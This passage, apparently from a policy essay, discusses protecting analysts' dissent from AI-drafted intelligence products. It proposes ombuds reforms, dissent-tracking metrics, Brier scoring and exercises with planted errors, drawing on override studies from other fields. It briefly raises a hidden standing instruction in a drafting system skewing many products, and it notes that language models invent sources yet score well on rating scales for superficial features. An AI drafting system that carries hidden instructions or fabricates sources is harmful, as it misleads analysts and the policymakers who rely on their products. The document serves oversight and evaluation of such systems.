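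The story also contains evidence in the agency's favor. Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of it, *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, reports that most respondents were satisfied with their direct managers and that many criticized Gabbard rather than the CIA. CIA spokesperson Liz Lyons said the agency remained committed to independent analysis. The survey measures what employees fear, not how many judgments anyone changed. Still, an analyst who trusts her manager but fears the officials above him may keep a dissent to herself without anyone telling her to.

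### Reforming the office

Curlee wants Congress to give the ombuds a direct reporting line to the intelligence committees and the protections of an inspector general, including advance written notice of any removal. A fixed term, perhaps five years, would add some security by making it harder to disguise a dismissal as routine rotation. It would also keep an ineffective ombuds in office longer, so the law would need to allow removal for neglect or misconduct.

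These protections don't guarantee independence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Curlee doubts that any reform can restrain an administration willing to bend the law, but she argues for making such interference harder. Even a late notice creates a record that someone can investigate.

Reporting to Congress would help most when the director is the subject of the complaint. The CIA ombudsman already reports to Congress, so ODNI would not have to invent a procedure. But Cotton's and Warner's reactions to the retractions suggest that a committee may split along party lines over what counts as bias. Analysts might also stay silent if they expected the parties to use their complaints against each other. Regular reports could give only the number and types of complaints. The ombuds could send names and case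 details to senior committee members from both parties only after finding serious interference.

Just Security proposes going further, with a standing review board outside ODNI that could receive complaints about manipulation or suppression. An ombuds would then not have to investigate a superior. But the board would be another office with access to highly classified drafts, and it would add a fourth option for an analyst who already has trouble choosing between an ombuds, an AI officer and an inspector general. Congress could limit the board to complaints about the director and the director's immediate staff.

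For AI drafts, giving the ombuds a clear power to open inquiries without a complaint would probably help more than any of these changes. The existing words, "as appropriate, initiate inquiries", may already allow this, but they appear in a clause about being available to analysts, and a cautious ombuds could read them as requiring a complaint. Analysts can't complain about an instruction that is hidden from them. An ombuds who could inspect the standing instructions for a few drafting systems each quarter, with a technician's help and a right to see the logs, might find a hidden instruction before it had influenced hundreds of products.

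Curlee also proposes that any recall or substantive revision include a written rationale, preserve any dissents and be sent to the intelligence committees. She would make the clearance panel's findings binding and have the ombuds review the removal of any NIC chair. Most of these protections would need new legislation.

An agency can make a smaller improvement on its own. A 2022 law in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* subchapter already requires annual training on ICD 203, including how to report bias and politicization. Trainers could add the case of a manager who tells an analyst to accept an AI draft, and give analysts the name of someone to call the same day if this happens to them.

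## Checking whether dissent survives

An office can follow all of this advice and still publish only two or three dissents a year. That could mean that analysts nearly always agree with the AI drafts, that they disagreed but were won over by a good argument, or that they disagreed and gave up. The published products look the same in all three cases. Counting complaints to the ombuds doesn't help much, because an analyst who quietly drops a dissent usually wants to avoid trouble.

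To tell these cases apart, the manager needs to know what analysts thought before they opened the draft. Their prior judgments supply this.

### Following each disagreement to its end

An office first has to decide what counts as a difference. It can use the test for printing a dissent, which is a gap of at least 20 percentage points or an objection that the draft claims more than its evidence allows. Each difference then reaches the reader, gets dropped with a stated reason, or gets dropped without one. The record should also show who dropped it, because a manager may give a reason for overruling an analyst without persuading her.

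Suppose an office published 400 products in a year, each with one main judgment and one prior judgment. The analyst's view differed from the draft in 100 of them. The office published 30 of those differences as dissents, and analysts dropped the other 70, 45 with a reason and 25 without one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What a manager can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rate | 100 of 400 | 25% | How much disagreement existed before anyone read the draft |
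| Publication rate | 30 of 100 | 30% | How much of that disagreement reached the reader |
| Explained drops | 45 of 100 | 45% | How often analysts may have changed their minds for good reasons |
| Unexplained drops | 25 of 100 | 25% | How often analysts may have given up |

Someone who counted only the printed dissents would find them in 7.5% of products and know nothing about the other 70 disagreements.

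A difference rate of 25% suggests that analysts are still forming their own views. A rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are excellent, or that analysts are reading them before filing their own entries. A sudden fall is easier to interpret than a low level. If the rate dropped from 25% to 10% in a year when neither the drafting model nor the mix of subjects changed, the manager should look for a change in how analysts work.

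There is no correct publication rate. An office that published all 100 differences would be ignoring what analysts learned from the drafts. The manager should read some of the 45 explanations before being reassured by them, and should count a drop as unexplained if its explanation cites no specific report or argument.

The manager should look first at the 25 unexplained drops. If 20 of them came within two hours of a deadline, analysts probably need more time. If 20 came from one branch, the manager should find out how its supervisor treats objections.

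All these rates leave out products for which nobody recorded a prior judgment. If the office published 600 products but had recorded prior judgments for only 400, the missing 200 would probably include many urgent ones, where analysts face the most pressure to accept the draft.

### Scoring who was right

A fifth measure is how often published and dropped dissents later proved right. For forecasts, an office can use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

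(*p* − *o*)²

*p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In the embassy case, the analyst estimated a 60% chance of an attack. Here we read the draft's "unlikely" as 30% instead of 35% to keep the numbers round.

| Outcome | Analyst (60%) | Draft (30%) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
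| Attack | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | Analyst |
| No attack | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | Draft |

A single case can't show whose probability was better, because even a perfect forecaster would often get the worse score. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 60%. Four times in ten, no attack comes and the draft gets the better score even though its probability was wrong. If the same disagreement arose in many unrelated cases, the draft would still have the better total about 17% of the time after 10 cases, 8% after 25 and 2% after 50. Few analysts will disagree with a draft 50 times on questions with clear answers, so an office should pool cases from many analysts and subjects.

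The Brier score also gives analysts no reason to exaggerate. An analyst who thinks an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.24. If she says 90% to get attention, her expected score worsens to 0.33.

With scores for all 100 differences, the office might find the following (the results are again invented).

| What happened to the difference | Number | Analyst scored better than the draft | Share |
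|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Dropped with a reason | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Dropped without a reason | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The draft was the better forecast in most of these disagreements, but it was the worse one in three out of ten published dissents, so those were still worth a reader's attention. The dissents that analysts dropped with an explanation proved right least often, so analysts seem to have chosen sensibly what to abandon. The last row would worry a manager, because the office may be losing some of its best objections. But 10 out of 25 is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

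Many intelligence professionals have doubted that anyone can score their estimates. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list the usual objections: a probability is never simply right or wrong, every question is unique, analysts would have to state numbers, and scoring would cost too much. They accept Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument that agencies can at least partly overcome these difficulties. ODNI already asks analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly because clarity "permits assessment for accuracy".

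A harder problem is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the analyst's dissent leads police to raid the flat and the group calls off its attack, she scores 0.36, even though her judgment may have been the most useful of the year. Only published dissents can have this effect, so they will tend to look worse than they were when compared with dropped ones. Scorers should exclude cases where officials acted on the warning and report how many they excluded.

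### Planting errors in exercise drafts

Scores take months to accumulate, and they can't show whether a reviewer noticed a problem in the draft. An office can test that directly by giving reviewers exercise drafts that contain deliberate errors. It should never plant errors in live drafts, because one could reach an ambassador, and reviewers who knew about the practice might assume a real mistake was a test.

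The errors should resemble those that matter in practice. One exercise draft might leave out the report about the flat. Another might call a source unreliable when the file shows it is reliable, or use "unlikely" where the evidence supports "likely". Reviewers need access to the original reports so they can spot any that the draft omits.

If reviewers catch 14 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 35%. The usual 95% range for a rate like this is:

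0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40)

That gives roughly 20% to 50%. The office can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss at least half of such errors, but it can't say much more. If they caught 20 of 40 the next year, the apparent 15-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could be luck. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. If a few reviewers each handled many of the 40, the real uncertainty is wider than the formula implies, because one careless person could account for many of the misses.

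The exercise needs sound passages as well. If reviewers object to 35% of those too, they are objecting at random. The office should also ask afterwards, in confidence, which errors people noticed but didn't report. Suppose reviewers say they noticed 8 of the 26 unreported errors. Better access to evidence might help with the other 18, but the 8 are a sign that people don't feel able to speak up. Reviewers are probably more alert in an exercise than in their ordinary work, so the true catch rate is likely to be lower than the measured one.

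### Override rates in other fields

No intelligence agency appears to have published figures on how often its analysts reject AI drafts. Some other public services record how often staff depart from an algorithm's recommendation. In one of them, a software fault introduced errors that tested whether staff would catch them, as deliberately planted errors would.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to children named in each call. The software labeled some high-risk cases "mandatory" investigations, but staff could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied decisions on 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). After the tool arrived, staff declined to investigate 34% of the cases it labeled mandatory.

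The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some scores. Staff investigated 57% of the cases wrongly given the mandatory label and overrode the label in the other 43%. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others.

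So the staff could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, though they still followed most of the wrong labels. A wrong label doesn't prove that an investigation was unnecessary, since the call itself may have justified one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could see the underlying records and had learned the job without the tool. An intelligence agency shouldn't expect new analysts who have only reviewed AI drafts to do as well.

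The figures are about nine years old. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, by the county's human services department (2024), describes a system that selects a default decision for both high-risk and low-risk cases. Supervisors can override the default "and do so regularly", which suggests that overrides have continued but doesn't give their rate.

A more recent trial shows why an agency shouldn't treat agreement with a tool as the goal. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child-protection teams in another county access to a similar score for some of 4,681 cases. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions where it was available, but they did not simply follow it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in cases where the teams had access to the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams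 did better than the algorithm would have alone, and that forcing them to investigate every high-scoring case would not have helped. Part of the benefit may have come from the teams' discussions, which focused more on what had changed in a family. The trial measured outcomes with hospital records, which the child-protection agency did not control. An intelligence office should likewise have someone outside the office decide whether a forecast came true.

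Evidence from courts is less favorable to human overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Kentucky in which judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. They also describe a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses. An intelligence office should therefore break its figures down by subject and by the direction of the error, because its analysts may challenge drafts that exaggerate a threat more readily than drafts that play it down, or the reverse.

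In policing, the best-known figure comes from Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, although they could change it. That could mean the scores were nearly always sound, or that officers seldom questioned them. Neither an overall agreement rate nor a low number of dissents is enough to tell which.

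### Whether product ratings would catch the problem

Existing quality reviews can help check whether dissent survives only if different raters give similar scores to the same product. ICD 203 requires every agency to evaluate its products against the analytic standards, and ODNI has a detailed rating scale for doing so.

Marcoci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with postgraduate students in London, who rated short reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured the consistency of the ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, below 0.40 is poor and above 0.60 is good. In the first experiment, 41 students had no training beyond reading the rating scale, and consistency was 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes agreeing on how to rate a practice report, and consistency was 0.61. The correlation between the students' ratings and those of experienced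 evaluators also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

The improvement is uncertain. The 95% range for the trained students ran from −0.10 to 0.89, so their true agreement could be anywhere from uselessly low to excellent. The researchers had also chosen the reports that produced the least agreement in the first experiment, and agreement on those would probably have risen somewhat without any training. Students who had practiced together then rated the same report, so they may have learned their group's interpretation of the standards more than the standards themselves. Even after practice, they disagreed a good deal about sources, accuracy and logic.

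In a larger experiment, reported in *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 trained raters each scored 64 reports. Consistency was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters. At ODNI, two reviewers already rate each product independently and a third checks the result. An office that relies on one reviewer should put little weight on small differences in scores.

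The method of combining scores matters too. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, asks whether and how to calculate an overall score. In the second London experiment, consistency fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the researchers gave some standards more weight than others.

None of these experiments tested the part of ICD 203 most relevant to dissent, the clause about bringing significant differences to customers' attention. The researchers left out the standard containing that clause, which covers changes in judgment, because their invented problems had no earlier analysis to compare against. A rater who sees only the finished product couldn't apply the clause well anyway. If the analyst's dissent never reached the page, the rater would have no reason to mark down the embassy assessment.

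AI drafts may also score well on the scale for superficial reasons. One rater in the 2019 study complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarizes a study by John Borek and Seth Marcotte, who used the ODNI scale to rate text from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The models did poorly at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from judgments, but received their highest ratings for analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument. Even the three token alternatives in the embassy draft might have earned a high rating for analysis of alternatives.

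In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence staff asks for research on how to verify that language models comply with ICD 203's standards when they do intelligence work. The staff notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that models sometimes invent sources. An evaluator would therefore have to rate several drafts written from the same evidence, and trace their citations, before concluding much about a model. The page doesn't report any results.

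### Quotas, show and blacklists

Tying someone's career to any of these figures can do harm. If headquarters decides that dissents should appear in 10% of products, the office in the example needs ten more, and the easiest way to get them is to print objections that nobody holds strongly. Such dissents might cluster at the end of the reporting year or just above the 20-point minimum, and they would probably prove right less often than the others. A target of zero unexplained drops would be just as easy to meet, because analysts could type "persuaded by the draft" every time.

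Managers could also use the records to find analysts who cause trouble. This would be unfair, partly because some analysts would have high counts by chance. Suppose 20 analysts each handled 20 of the 400 products, and all were equally inclined to disagree. If they averaged five differences each, about two of the 20 would still have eight or more. Others would have high counts because they cover subjects on which the model is weak, and the office has the most to learn from those analysts. Once analysts suspect that managers are using the records this way, they will start recording prior judgments that match the draft, and the difference rate will no longer measure how often they disagree.

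The ombuds is better placed than a line manager to keep the individual records. ICD 203 already makes ODNI's ombuds responsible for setting requirements for tracking complaints and identifying measures of how well the program works. Managers could receive yearly totals for groups of at least ten analysts. Breaking those totals down by subject would still expose the only analyst who follows a particular armed group, so the ombuds should sometimes withhold a useful breakdown.

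Congress receives less information than this. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004) require a yearly report on the number and themes of complaints to analytic ombuds, but the requirement expires in December 2027. In December 2025 Congress also repealed the requirement for a yearly briefing on ODNI's product reviews. If an office had 25 unexplained drops but no complaints, the drops would not appear in the complaint report. The report could include the difference rate and the number of unexplained drops in two lines, without identifying anyone.

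Keeping these records from managers can make it harder to give analysts credit for dissents that proved right. An agency can manage this by letting each analyst decide whether to share her record. She could ask the ombuds for a certified copy and include it in her appraisal, but her manager would have no right to request it. Analysts with good records would be more likely to include them, and managers might come to think less of those who didn't, so appraisal forms shouldn't have a standard box for the record.
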